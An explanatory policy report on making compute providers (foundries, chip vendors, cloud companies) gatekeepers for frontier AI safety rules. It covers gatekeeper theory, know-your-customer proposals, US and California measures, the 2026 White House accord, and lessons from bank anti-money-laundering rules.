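# Cloud companies and chipmakers as enforcers of AI safety requirements

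## What would it mean for a compute owner to enforce AI safety rules?

Training the most capable AI systems takes very large amounts of computing power, or *compute*, and a few firms make, own and rent out most of the machines that supply it. Under proposals for enforcement by compute owners, these firms would withhold chips or computing time from any developer that had not met a stated safety or security requirement. In most versions, a government writes the requirement and the compute owner checks whether the developer has met it.

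The developers in question are *frontier developers*, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They need compute for the *training run*, the long computation that produces a model, and for *inference*, the use of the finished model. A compute owner could refuse to supply it at either point. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on inference governance, notes that the firms that allocate training clusters also serve inference requests, so the same identity checks and record-keeping duties could in principle apply to both.

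### The supply chain, and where each firm could refuse

Developers get compute through three kinds of supplier. A *foundry*, such as TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures chips that other firms design. It could refuse to make a chip, or make it only if the designer accepted conditions on later sales. A *chip vendor*, such as Nvidia or AMD, designs *AI chips* (processors specialised for training and running AI), has a foundry make them, and sells them. It could turn a buyer away, or reserve scarce chips for buyers who agree to screen their own customers.

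The data-centre owner then installs the chips by the thousand and supplies the power, cooling and networking. The largest owners, *hyperscalers* such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out capacity worldwide, often through *infrastructure as a service*, in which customers rent raw computing power and run whatever software they choose. Such an owner could reject a customer, limit how many chips the customer uses, or shut down a running job. The developer, the firm whose conduct the safety rule governs, is at the end of the chain.

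The further up the supply chain a company is, the less precisely it can target a refusal. A foundry receives a chip design and an order for wafers long before anyone trains a model on the chips, so its refusal would affect careful and careless developers alike. A data-centre owner has a continuing relationship with each customer and can stop a single job. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest statement of the idea that compute owners could enforce safety rules. Largely for this reason, it builds its scheme around data centres and presents it as more precise than controls on hardware sales.

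One company can fill several roles in the compute supply chain. Google, for example, designs chips, runs data centres and trains frontier models. Heim and colleagues therefore use the term *compute provider* for any firm that supplies large-scale computing power for AI work, whether to customers or to its own AI division, so that no company can escape the rules by calling its usage internal. Enforcing the rules in an integrated firm is harder, because one department would have to refuse another. Only the chip vendor or the foundry could refuse from outside the firm.

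### Why regulators look to compute

An AI model is the product of data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, and anyone who obtains a copy can copy it again. Chips are objects. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, derive four advantages for a regulator from this difference:

- Compute is detectable, because training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity.
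- It is excludable, since a supplier can give a chip to one party and deny it to another.
- It is quantifiable. The standard unit is the *FLOP*, one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and a rule can apply above a stated total. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models whose training took more than 10^25 operations.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, with several steps in the hands of a few firms and sometimes of one.

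Cost further limits which customers a rule would cover. The compute used to train leading systems grew by an estimated factor of 350 million over the 13 years to 2024, and Heim and colleagues have in mind workloads that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Few customers place orders of that size, so a rule aimed at them would not affect nearly everyone else who rents a server. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the longer study behind much of this argument, argues that compute lets governments see who is building what and influence which systems get built.

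The argument covers only models that need a lot of compute. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield concede that better algorithms and hardware steadily lower the compute needed for any fixed level of capability, and that some specialised models never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of the compute used for a model like GPT-4. *Beyond Training* also reports an objection from a writer named Alexander that capable open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, make control through compute partly obsolete, because deployment no longer depends on a small number of cloud companies. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield answer that as long as more compute keeps producing more capability, the most capable models will come from a small number of actors whom a regulator can reach. That answer supports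 supervising frontier models, but it does little for a regulator worried about a dangerous capability that only frontier models had three years ago and that now requires little compute.

### The theory of gatekeepers

Legal scholars call a party that enforces rules in this way a *gatekeeper*. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, defines the term as a private party able to disrupt wrongdoing by withholding cooperation from the wrongdoer. Gatekeeper liability penalises that party for failing to do so, and Kraakman asks when the law should impose it on someone who neither committed the misconduct nor chiefly profited from it. He had in mind accountants and lawyers, whose clients cannot easily commit certain frauds without their signature or opinion.

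*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) quotes Kraakman's four conditions for conscripting a gatekeeper and applies them to the internet. Compute owners meet some of these conditions better than others.

1. *Practicable penalties fail to deter serious misconduct.* Heim, Anderljung and Belfield argue that some harms from AI could be too large for any actor to compensate afterwards, which would justify intervening beforehand. But frontier developers are few, well known and rich. Zittrain describes internet regulators who turned to intermediaries because the individual wrongdoers were hard to find and had no money to pay damages, and neither is true here. A regulator that can fine a developer directly has to show what a gatekeeper adds. Timing is the likeliest answer, since a refusal comes before the training run and a fine comes after it.
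2. *The gatekeeper lacks sufficient private incentive to act.* A cloud company has its own reasons to exclude customers who do not pay or who attack its network. It has no comparable reason to exclude a large, solvent developer whose model might endanger strangers. The condition seems to hold, though a firm that needs compelling may also do the job badly.
3. *The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers.* This is the most doubtful of the four. Heim and colleagues say only that a provider can stop a customer from building a system "with that provider". The customer may go to a competitor, move abroad, or split the work among several firms. They accept the point, and make the success of their scheme depend on adoption by many countries and on common reporting standards across providers.
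4. *Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.* Here much depends on the requirement. Providers already meter their customers in order to bill them, so a rule about the quantity of compute is cheap to apply. A rule that the developer must have run a particular safety test is another matter, because Heim and colleagues found no way for a provider to confirm such a thing without access to the customer's code and data.

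Kraakman also included the burden on innocent third parties, meaning the friction that policing creates between a gatekeeper and everyone else it serves. For a cloud company, those third parties would include every customer who rents machines on the understanding that the company does not inspect what runs on them.

Kraakman also distinguished three roles that a private party might play. In Zittrain's summary, a whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing to the authorities, a bouncer refuses to deal with parties who fail some simple test, and a chaperone monitors and influences a client through a deep, continuing relationship. A compute owner acts as a bouncer if it refuses developers who have no certificate, and as a chaperone if it has to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough. The chaperone role requires far more knowledge and access.

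A duty to report is less demanding than either. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) discusses a proposal by Gadinis and Mangels under which gatekeepers would meet their duty by reporting their suspicions to regulators, and would not have to take further steps that might disrupt the wrongdoing. Some schemes for compute providers also require only reporting. They may be useful, but they leave the decision to act and the means of acting with the state.

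### The compute owner as an intermediary

Kraakman's theory explains when to penalise a private party for failing to withhold its cooperation. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) later described the wider working relationship by adding an intermediary to the usual model of a regulator and a target. The intermediary may interpret the rules, help the target comply, monitor it, punish it, or tell the regulator which rules are failing. For compute, the regulator is a government body, the target is the frontier developer, and the intermediary is the compute owner.

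Regulators use intermediaries to supply what they lack themselves, which Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal group into operational capacity, expertise, independence and legitimacy. Compute owners have strong operational capacity, since they control the machines and deal with the developer every day. Their expertise is in running hardware, which is different from judging whether a model is dangerous. Their independence is weak. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal warn that an intermediary may give in to a regulated company that pays for its services and can choose another provider, and a frontier developer is in that position with a cloud company that wants its business.

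Their model also allows for chains of intermediaries, which suggests a way to divide the work. An independent auditor could examine the developer and issue a *compliance attestation*, a signed statement that the developer has met a given requirement. The compute owner would then only check that the attestation exists and is valid, and could refuse service if it wasn't, leaving the judgement about safety to the auditor. A known weakness of this arrangement is that intermediaries tend to lobby for rules they can check on paper, which are cheaper to apply than rules about what happens in practice.

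### Four roles for a compute provider

Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers would be securers, record keepers, verifiers and, "in some cases, even enforcers".

| Role | What the provider does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects the developer's models and data, physically and against intrusion | Keeping thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model |
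| Record keeper | Collects and keeps high-level data on customers and their usage | Tracing a system that caused harm to the company that trained it |
| Verifier | Actively checks who customers are and whether their statements are true | Testing a developer's claim that it trained several small models and not one large one |
| Enforcer | Restricts compute for customers who break the rules | Refusing a large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government |

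Airlines already do all four. They maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and deny boarding. Banks have similar duties towards their customers.

Some roles require more work from the provider than others. Record keeping is mostly a by-product of running the business, whereas verification requires the provider to investigate. A provider can also enforce rules without relying on its own checks, for example by acting on police intelligence or carrying out a regulator's decision to deny a licence. If it discovers a violation itself, it might report this to the authorities without restricting the customer's service. Sanctions could range from slowing a customer's access or stopping a single job to imposing a fine or closing the account.

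In 2024, Heim and colleagues judged that closing a customer's account was highly feasible for cloud providers, which already did it routinely. Providers could block a particular model only if they could observe the customer's code or data. The easiest sanction was therefore also the least precise, and closing the account of a developer that serves millions of people through the same provider would cut those people off as well. Heim and colleagues offer their scheme as a conceptual model to start a debate and say that it is not a blueprint.

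### Choice, contract and law

Compute owners could impose the same condition for three quite different reasons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes making access to the newest AI chips conditional on joining a regulatory scheme, whose members would, among other things, share safety test results with the government. Suppose a cloud company adopts a similar rule and doesn't allow a large training run until the developer has shared its results.

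A compute owner might enforce safety rules by choice, through its terms of service. Heim and colleagues favour this as a form of self-regulation that need not wait for legislation. But the company can waive its own conditions, and a rival that wants the customer need not adopt them. No public authority has approved the conditions, and none can object if the company drops them.

Alternatively, a contract with a government might require the company to impose the condition. Governments buy cloud services and subsidise chip production (the US and EU chip laws each involve about $50 billion, according to Heim, Anderljung and Belfield), and a purchase or subsidy agreement could oblige the company to screen its AI customers. The company could then no longer drop the condition at will, but the obligation would bind only firms that signed, and only for the life of the agreement.

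In the third arrangement, the law imposes the duty on every provider within its jurisdiction and penalises those that serve a non-compliant developer. This is gatekeeper liability in Kraakman's sense. Compute providers already have legal duties about what customers do on their machines, including duties to detect and report child sexual abuse material.

A customer may not be able to tell from its contract whether a rule is the compute owner's own or is backed by a regulator. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes regulators who require firms to write a right to inspect third parties into their contracts, and then to pressure or punish those that break the rules. Van Loo sees this as a promising tool for regulators short of resources, but warns that a badly designed version creates a wide area of unaccountable authority.

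### Export controls are a different kind of rule

Chip sellers already refuse customers when the law requires it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, restricts sales of advanced AI chips. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield describe the aim as undercutting Chinese access to leading-edge AI. These controls show that a government can make compute suppliers refuse sales, but not that anyone has tested a model for safety.

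Export rules depend mainly on who the customer is and where it is based, whereas safety rules depend on what the customer does and how carefully it does it. Some export rules, called *end-use controls*, do depend on the purpose of the work, such as whether it serves a foreign weapons programme, but not on the developer's testing. An American developer that skipped every safety test could therefore buy chips at home without breaking export rules, while a Chinese developer with exemplary precautions could still be barred from buying them.

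Export rules and safety rules both require *know your customer* (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is before and while a firm serves it. Without them, a provider cannot match a safety certificate to a developer. These checks are often enough to enforce an export rule, but to enforce a safety rule the provider would also need evidence about the training run itself.

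## Who has proposed this, and what has become law?

Microsoft, a cloud company, was among the first to propose know-your-customer checks for AI. Its May 2023 paper, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, called for government licences for developers of highly capable models and for the data centres that run them. A data-centre operator would have to show the licensing authority that its cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture were adequate, and possibly that it complied with export controls. AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid, could run only in licensed data centres, so that the data-centre operator could stop a system if the developer's controls failed.

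Microsoft also proposed duties it called "KY3C", for knowing one's cloud, customer and content. A developer would have to know the cloud on which it trained and deployed its model. For sensitive uses, the company dealing directly with the customer, whether the developer, an application maker or the cloud operator, would have to know who the customer was. AI-generated content would carry a label so that the public could recognize it.

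Under this plan the regulator, not the cloud company, would have judged customers' safety work when it licensed their models, and the data centre's licence would have depended mostly on the data centre's own security. Microsoft could also expect to meet such conditions more easily than a small competitor. Egan and Heim (2023) welcomed the company's support in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, but warned that the government would need outside experts to keep industry from capturing the regulator.

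### A scheme for checking the largest customers

Egan and Heim worked the idea out in detail for the United States, where in 2023 no law required cloud companies to verify customers' identities before renting them advanced AI chips. They proposed identity checks to help with export control and AI oversight. Chinese companies that could not buy controlled chips could still rent them through the cloud, and the government had no reliable way to learn who was training the most capable models.

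The duties would begin at a threshold of total compute, set at first near the amount used to train GPT-4. Such a run costs an estimated $50 million, so only a handful of models would reach the threshold. Providers could apply it by converting the chip-hours in their billing records into operations. Egan and Heim suggest warning customers at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached it without completing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers use far less compute than this or far more.

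Above the threshold, the provider would have duties to record, report and refuse:

- *Record.* The provider would collect the company's registration details and the names of its directors, along with the nationality, home address and identity number of each beneficial owner (a person who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it). It would check these details against government registers, note the stated purpose of the work, and look into anyone to whom the customer sublet the compute.
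- *Report.* It would tell the government about any customer that matched an official "high-risk" profile. It would also keep watching usage for signs that the work had changed, such as a customer who had asked for inference capacity and seemed to be training a model.
- *Refuse.* It would deny above-threshold compute to unlicensed customers on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties subject to special export restrictions, and would pause or end service when the government ordered it to.

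Nearly all the suggested warning signs concern nationality, sanctions or the source of a customer's money. The only one directly about the model is a request for much more compute than developers typically use for the most advanced existing systems. A careless American developer with transparent finances who ordered a typical amount of compute would trigger none of these warning signs.

Egan and Heim propose only one safety requirement, which would apply if the voluntary safety and security commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023 became mandatory. A provider would then seek confirmation that a customer had put safe-development practices in place before giving it access. Egan and Heim accept that providers would find it hard to verify even what a customer planned to do with the compute. The government would therefore have learned through the scheme who was training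 large models, and could have added safety requirements later.

Egan and Heim also wanted to cover companies that train models on their own chips. They thought this would probably need a new executive order, since the existing one dealt only with firms that rent out computing power.

### Proposals that make compute conditional on safety

Other proposals would set conditions on the sale of chips. Egan and Heim cite a suggestion by Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the AI company Inflection, that the United States should allow sales of the most advanced chips only to buyers who agree to minimum standards. The chip vendor would refuse other buyers, before anyone had planned a particular training run.

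*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes how the requirements attached to chip access could tighten over time. At first, a developer would notify the government of a planned training run. Later it might have to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually it might need a regulator's approval to begin. Regulators could also decide whether the finished model was safe enough to release.

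Data centres would have to help expose undeclared runs. Auditors would receive anonymised usage reports and could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run. The authorities would halt any run that broke the rules, and could penalise the data centre as well as the developer. This goes further towards gatekeeper liability than the 2023 scheme, because the data centre could be at fault for what it hosted. Regulators and independent assessors would still judge safety.

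*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button" that would stop training above a set amount of compute. Customer checks and chip licences would block most violations in advance. Inspectors would audit supply chains and computing logs to find the rest, and regulators could then seize chips or fine data centres. The proposal also includes limits built into the chips, some of which still need development.

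Al Ramiah and colleagues reject tests for dangerous capabilities as the main trigger for a pause, arguing that a test cannot catch a danger nobody has thought of. They would use broad capability tests to lower the compute limit as training methods become more efficient. A compute owner could apply this limit fairly easily because it restricts only the amount of compute. But a developer could not exceed it during the pause just by being careful, so the limit is a cap on AI development and only loosely a way to enforce safety standards. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not assume that governments have the political will to adopt it.

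### Two executive orders and an unfinished rule

The US government's first step was Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021. It told the Commerce Department to make infrastructure-as-a-service providers verify the identity of foreign customers. The order was meant to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers under false names and abandoning them before investigators arrived, and had nothing to do with frontier AI. Egan and Heim proposed building on it, with a light check for every customer and full due diligence for the few above the AI threshold.

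President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and total capacity to the government. It also directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring cloud companies to report large AI training runs by foreign customers.

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the order's reporting threshold for such a run was 10^26 operations on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That cluster would reach the threshold in about twelve days at its theoretical maximum speed, or about a month at 40% of that speed.

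Commerce published its proposed rule in January 2024, combining the demands of both orders.

| Element | What the proposed rule would have required |
|---|---|
| Customer identification | A written programme for telling foreign customers from American ones and verifying the foreign ones, using details such as name, address, source of payment, email, telephone number and IP address |
| Beneficial owners | Similar checks on the people who own at least 25% of a foreign customer or exercise substantial control over it |
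| Foreign resellers | Equivalent checks by firms abroad that resell an American provider's services |
| Large training runs | A report to Commerce when a provider knows of a transaction that could let a foreign person train a large model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity |
| Special measures | Refusal or restriction of accounts when Commerce so orders for a particular foreign person or country |
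| Oversight | Record keeping and a yearly certification to Commerce |

A provider with an adequate programme for deterring abuse could have sought an exemption from the identification duties. The training report came closest to a safety check. It would have covered the estimated number of operations, the expected dates, the type of chip, and the customer's cybersecurity practices, including its protection of model weights. But the provider would only have had to pass this information on, not decide whether the protection was good enough, and it could have kept serving a customer whose answers were alarming unless Commerce intervened.

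Cloud companies and their trade associations objected that the definition of infrastructure services was too broad and that the checks would burden ordinary customers. They also argued that determined criminals would use stolen identities, that legitimate foreign customers would move to non-American providers, and that the rule could conflict with foreign privacy laws.

The stolen-identity objection is strong against a check on everyone who rents a server but weaker against a check on frontier training, because, as Egan and Heim point out, orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team and a negotiated contract. Objections about what providers know are harder to answer. If a provider must report only the training runs it knows about, it will report few of them if it avoids learning what its customers do. A stricter duty would push it to find out.

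Commerce had not issued a final rule when Biden left office. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had instructed the department to require the training reports. The revocation did not cancel the order Trump issued in 2021, which is the basis for the identification duties. It is unclear what his administration intends to do with those duties, and the proposed rule is not binding until Commerce makes it final. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips is an export control and does not require safety testing of customers' models.

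### California's attempt

California's legislature came closer to imposing a duty on compute owners solely for AI safety. Senate Bill 1047, which it passed in August 2024, mainly covered developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. A separate section covered operators of computing clusters of the size defined in Biden's order, whether their customers were American or foreign.

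When a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the operator would have had to:

- establish the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- repeat the check before each further use on that scale;
- log the IP addresses from which the customer connected, with dates and times;
- keep records of its checks for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request; and
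- be able to shut down promptly all the resources the customer was using to train or run models.

The shutdown capability went beyond anything in the federal proposal. But the bill did not require operators to use it when a developer broke the safety rules, or to ask whether the developer had written the safety plan that another part of the bill required. An operator could have kept supplying a customer it knew was training a covered model. The penalties were also small for companies of this size, at up to $50,000 for an operator's first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a cap of $10 million for related violations.

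Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected to regulating models by their size and cost, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. In his veto message, he mentioned the suppliers of computing power only when describing the bill, and he did not argue against customer checks themselves. His main objection still applies to those checks, because a cluster operator's duties would have begun at the same size threshold.

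A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, Senate Bill 53, which dropped the duties of cluster operators. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

The main frontier AI laws place their requirements on developers. The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Act defines the provider as the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. That company must also secure the model's physical infrastructure, so if it rents its machines, it has to make sure that its cloud company's security is adequate.

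New York's RAISE Act also regulates large developers. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a series of state laws that require transparency plans, incident reports and, in Illinois, safety audits. It also reports that California has created a process for validating AI auditors. An approved auditor could one day issue a compliance attestation that a cloud company might check, but somebody would still have to require cloud companies to check it.

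Congress has considered both approaches. In April 2024 four senators, including Mitt Romney, published a framework under which firms selling or renting large amounts of AI hardware would vet their customers and report large purchases or usage. The more recent FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, focuses on internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring's summary.

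None of the laws described here requires a compute provider to check that a customer has met safety requirements before serving it. Such a duty may exist elsewhere, since national rules on cloud services and AI are numerous and change quickly. But the best-known Western laws on frontier AI do not include it, and the two American measures that came closest never took effect.

### What Nvidia and Google have promised

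The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a voluntary commitment by AI companies about their own systems. Nvidia and Google signed alongside Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The one-page text commits each of them to:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from gaining unintended access to other systems;
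- an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator; and
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the process and receives the auditors' reports.

For Google, these promises plainly concern its frontier models. For Nvidia, they make most sense as promises about the models it develops itself, since the controls apply to training and deployment, not to selling chips. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The quoted passages describe customers as people whose trust and confidence the companies hope to win. The passages do not commit Nvidia to ask what a buyer will do with its chips, or Google to check whether a developer renting its machines has an auditor.

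Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and AMD's chief executive Lisa Su attended the White House meeting but did not sign the Accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. If the Accord had required signatories to impose a condition on their customers, the requirement would not have covered two of the largest cloud companies or one of Nvidia's main competitors.

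NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) also notes that the Accord has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the signatories would form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that they also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and that their board committees will aim to meet by the same day. These milestones again concern the signatories' own controls, not their customers' conduct.

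The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could in theory use those meetings to agree on conditions for supplying compute. But competitors who jointly refuse a customer run a legal risk. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Egan and Heim foresaw a milder version of this problem in 2023, when they asked the government to clarify whether cloud companies could share information about customers who split their orders among several providers.

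### The Super Intelligence Force

Any federal change is likely to start with the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October 2026 to coordinate AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the group, which has 120 days to report. The report is due about 1 February 2027 if that period began with the announcement. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, counts from 15 October, when the group adopted its charter, which would move the deadline to about 12 February.

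At that first meeting, the Force commissioned a risk study from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The Force did not discuss new laws or rules there, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its most concrete project is a system through which AI companies would warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

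In an interview reported by MeriTalk (2026), Clayton spoke of requiring "frontier labs and other participants" to address harms, a phrase broad enough to include cloud companies. But he emphasized companies' responsibility for what their own AI products do. The mandatory reporting that the Force is considering would apply to AI developers.

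## What does banks' duty to check customers teach?

Know-your-customer rules for cloud companies would copy a system that banks have run for decades. *Money laundering* means making the proceeds of crime look like lawful income. Launderers usually need a bank at some point, so the US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later laws make banks check their customers and report suspicions to the government. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, collects the reports and writes many of the rules.

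### How a bank checks a customer

When a trading company asks a US bank for an account, the bank must first identify the company by collecting its name, address and tax number and checking them against documents or databases. If the bank can't establish who the customer is, it should not open the account.

Criminals can hide behind companies, so the bank must also identify the customer's beneficial owners. These include everyone with a stake of at least 25%, but only one of the people who run the company, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026). The bank must verify these people's identities, but it doesn't have to prove that they own the company. National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule* (2026) explains that the bank may take the customer's word on ownership unless it knows of facts that cast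 doubt on what the customer says. Since February 2026, FinCEN has let banks skip these checks in most cases when an existing customer opens another account.

Banks have little to check the customer's word against. Egan and Heim, who based their 2023 scheme for cloud companies on the bank rules, noted that companies registered in the United States would soon have to tell FinCEN who controlled them. FinCEN dropped that duty for US companies in March 2025 and made the change permanent in August 2026. Foreign companies must still report, but Foley Hoag's *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Eliminating Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements For U.S. Companies* (2026) warns that they could avoid this by setting up a company in the United States. A cloud company trying to find out who controls a new American customer would have the same problem as a bank.

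Next, the bank draws up a risk profile that describes what the customer does, where its money should come from and about how much it is likely to move. Software compares the account's transactions with this profile and raises alerts for employees to review. If the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves criminal money, it must send FinCEN a *suspicious activity report*, normally within 30 days. Because "reason to suspect" is enough, a bank can't escape the duty by not looking. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for cloud companies lacked this safeguard because it covered only training runs the companies knew about. Banks also report cash transactions of more than $10,000, whether or not they suspect anything.

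The bank must not tell the customer about a suspicious activity report, because a launderer who heard of it could move the money. Federal law protects the bank from lawsuits over the report. Government examiners inspect the bank's whole programme, including staff training and independent audits, and can fine the bank or restrict its business if the programme is inadequate.

A bank that reports a customer doesn't have to close the account, and the police sometimes ask it to keep the account open so they can watch it. In Kraakman's terms, a bank is mainly a whistleblower, though it has to act as a bouncer when it can't identify a customer or when sanctions forbid the business. Banking is therefore a better precedent for making compute providers report than for making them refuse service.

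### The same duties for a compute provider

| Bank's duty | Compute equivalent | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Verify the company ordering a large cluster | A firm that trains models on its own chips has no outside customer to identify |
| Find the beneficial owners | Find out who controls the developer | Ownership can reveal a sanctioned backer, but not careless training |
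| Rate the risk | Rate customers by planned compute and type of work | Banks have decades of criminal cases to learn from, and providers have almost none |
| Monitor transactions | Compare chip-hours and cluster design with the stated purpose | A bank sees the amount and the parties to a payment, while a provider may see only that the chips are busy |
| Report suspicions | Report to a government AI office | The office would first have to say what counts as suspicious |
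| Keep the report secret | Don't tell the developer | A developer that doesn't know about a problem can't fix it |
| Protection from lawsuits | Immunity for reporting | Immunity for reporting would not necessarily cover losses from a halted training run |
| Supervision and penalties | Examine and fine the provider | Examiners would need a standard for a good programme |

Secrecy is particularly unsuited to safety rules. A bank keeps quiet because it suspects the customer of deliberate crime, and the police may want to catch the customer in the act. A developer with poor security may not have noticed the weakness, and telling the developer would be the quickest way to get it fixed. Secrecy would make more sense if the provider suspected the developer of deception, such as hiding a large training run among several small orders.

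Banks are better able than cloud companies to catch customers who split their business among several providers. US law lets banks share information with one another about possible money laundering, and more than 7,200 institutions have registered to do so, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). FinCEN can also ask thousands of institutions at once whether they hold accounts for a named suspect. In fiscal 2025, it sent 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses. A regulator could send cloud companies a similar request to find out where else a developer was renting chips.

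Other parts of the system would also transfer easily. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, argued in 2023 that large cloud companies were already good at compliance because they had banks as customers, and that the rules would be easier to enforce because only a handful of cloud companies mattered for AI, while the United States had more than 4,000 banks. But it focused mostly on who the customer was. Under its approach, even a tiny workload would be reported if a terrorist group or a blacklisted Chinese company ran it. That makes sense for sanctions and export controls, but it would do little for a safety rule.

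### Does the bank system catch much crime?

Banks and other firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, along with 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions, according to FinCEN. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) also shows filings rising, but gives a lower figure of 4.1 million for calendar 2025, of which banks, savings associations and credit unions filed 2.2 million. The fiscal and calendar years are only three months apart, which is too little to explain the whole gap, so the two counts probably treat some filings differently.

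Investigators do use the reports. FinCEN says 88.6% of the cases IRS criminal investigators opened in fiscal 2025 had at least one Bank Secrecy Act filing about the main subject. But only 11.7% of their investigations began with one. The FBI links these filings to 38.8% of its active investigations into complex financial crime and 15.1% of those into international terrorism. A link doesn't show that the filing made a difference, since someone with a busy bank account may have prompted several filings for unrelated reasons.

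New leads might be even less useful to a regulator of frontier AI, because it would already know most of the companies able to train a frontier model. Records could still help the regulator investigate an accident or show that a developer had used more compute than it declared.

The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, surveyed 19 banks that reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed roughly 640,000 suspicious activity reports, so about 96% of the alerts led to no report. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports. The institute has an interest in making the system look wasteful, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. Even so, the banks reviewed many alerts for each report that law enforcement followed up on.

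The cost is also disputed. Egan and Heim cite LexisNexis Risk Solutions' estimate of $40.7 billion for US financial institutions in 2022 and $274.1 billion worldwide. In 2024, the same company estimated the cost for the United States and Canada together at $61 billion. LexisNexis sells compliance software and counts all work against financial crime, so these figures may overstate the cost of anti-money-laundering rules.

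The US Government Accountability Office studied 11 banks and found much lower compliance costs in 2018, about 2% of operating expenses for the smallest banks and less than 1% for the largest. Small cloud companies could face the same disadvantage if they had to build a compliance department for one or two customers.

*Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), by Ronald Pol, is the best-known attempt to compare these costs with results. Pol estimated that authorities recover about $3 billion a year from roughly $3 trillion in criminal proceeds, or about 0.1%, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what they recover.

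Both numbers in that fraction are unreliable. Nobody can observe criminal proceeds directly. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2016 that European authorities confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits, roughly ten times Pol's share. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday argued in 2018 that the available data were too poor to evaluate the system at all. Money recovered is also a narrow measure of success, because it leaves out criminals who went to prison without losing money and crimes that people never committed because they couldn't safely spend the proceeds. Pol's estimate is good evidence that most criminal money escapes confiscation, but it doesn't show how much crime there would be without the checks.

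### How large should the fines be?

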